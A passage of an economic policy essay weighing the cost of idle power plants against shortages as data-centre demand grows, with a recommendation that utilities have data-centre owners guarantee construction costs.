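The last row is based on an idle plant costing about $190 million a year, or a little over $0.9 billion over five years. Growth in ordinary demand matters so much because it can bring the plant into use sooner. In a broad boom, factories and electric cars might soon use the spare capacity. In the 1970s, demand grew too slowly for that. At the 3% growth of the 1980s, a system with 35% too much capacity would have needed ten years to use the excess.

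The comparison also leaves out who bears each cost. Data-centre owners lose most from a delay, while households may have to pay for an unneeded plant. A shortage could also hurt households through higher prices or blackouts, but grid operators can limit the harm by making data centres cut their use first. ERCOT has begun building a control-room system to make some large customers do this in emergencies. A data centre that agrees to use less power in the tightest hours of the year may not need a new power plant.

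Utilities should therefore do the cheap early work themselves, and ask data-centre owners to guarantee most of the cost before construction starts. The guarantee should last longer than Ohio's 12 years, closer to the life of the equipment, or the owners should pay more upfront. If owners refuse those terms, their refusal is also evidence about how much demand to expect.
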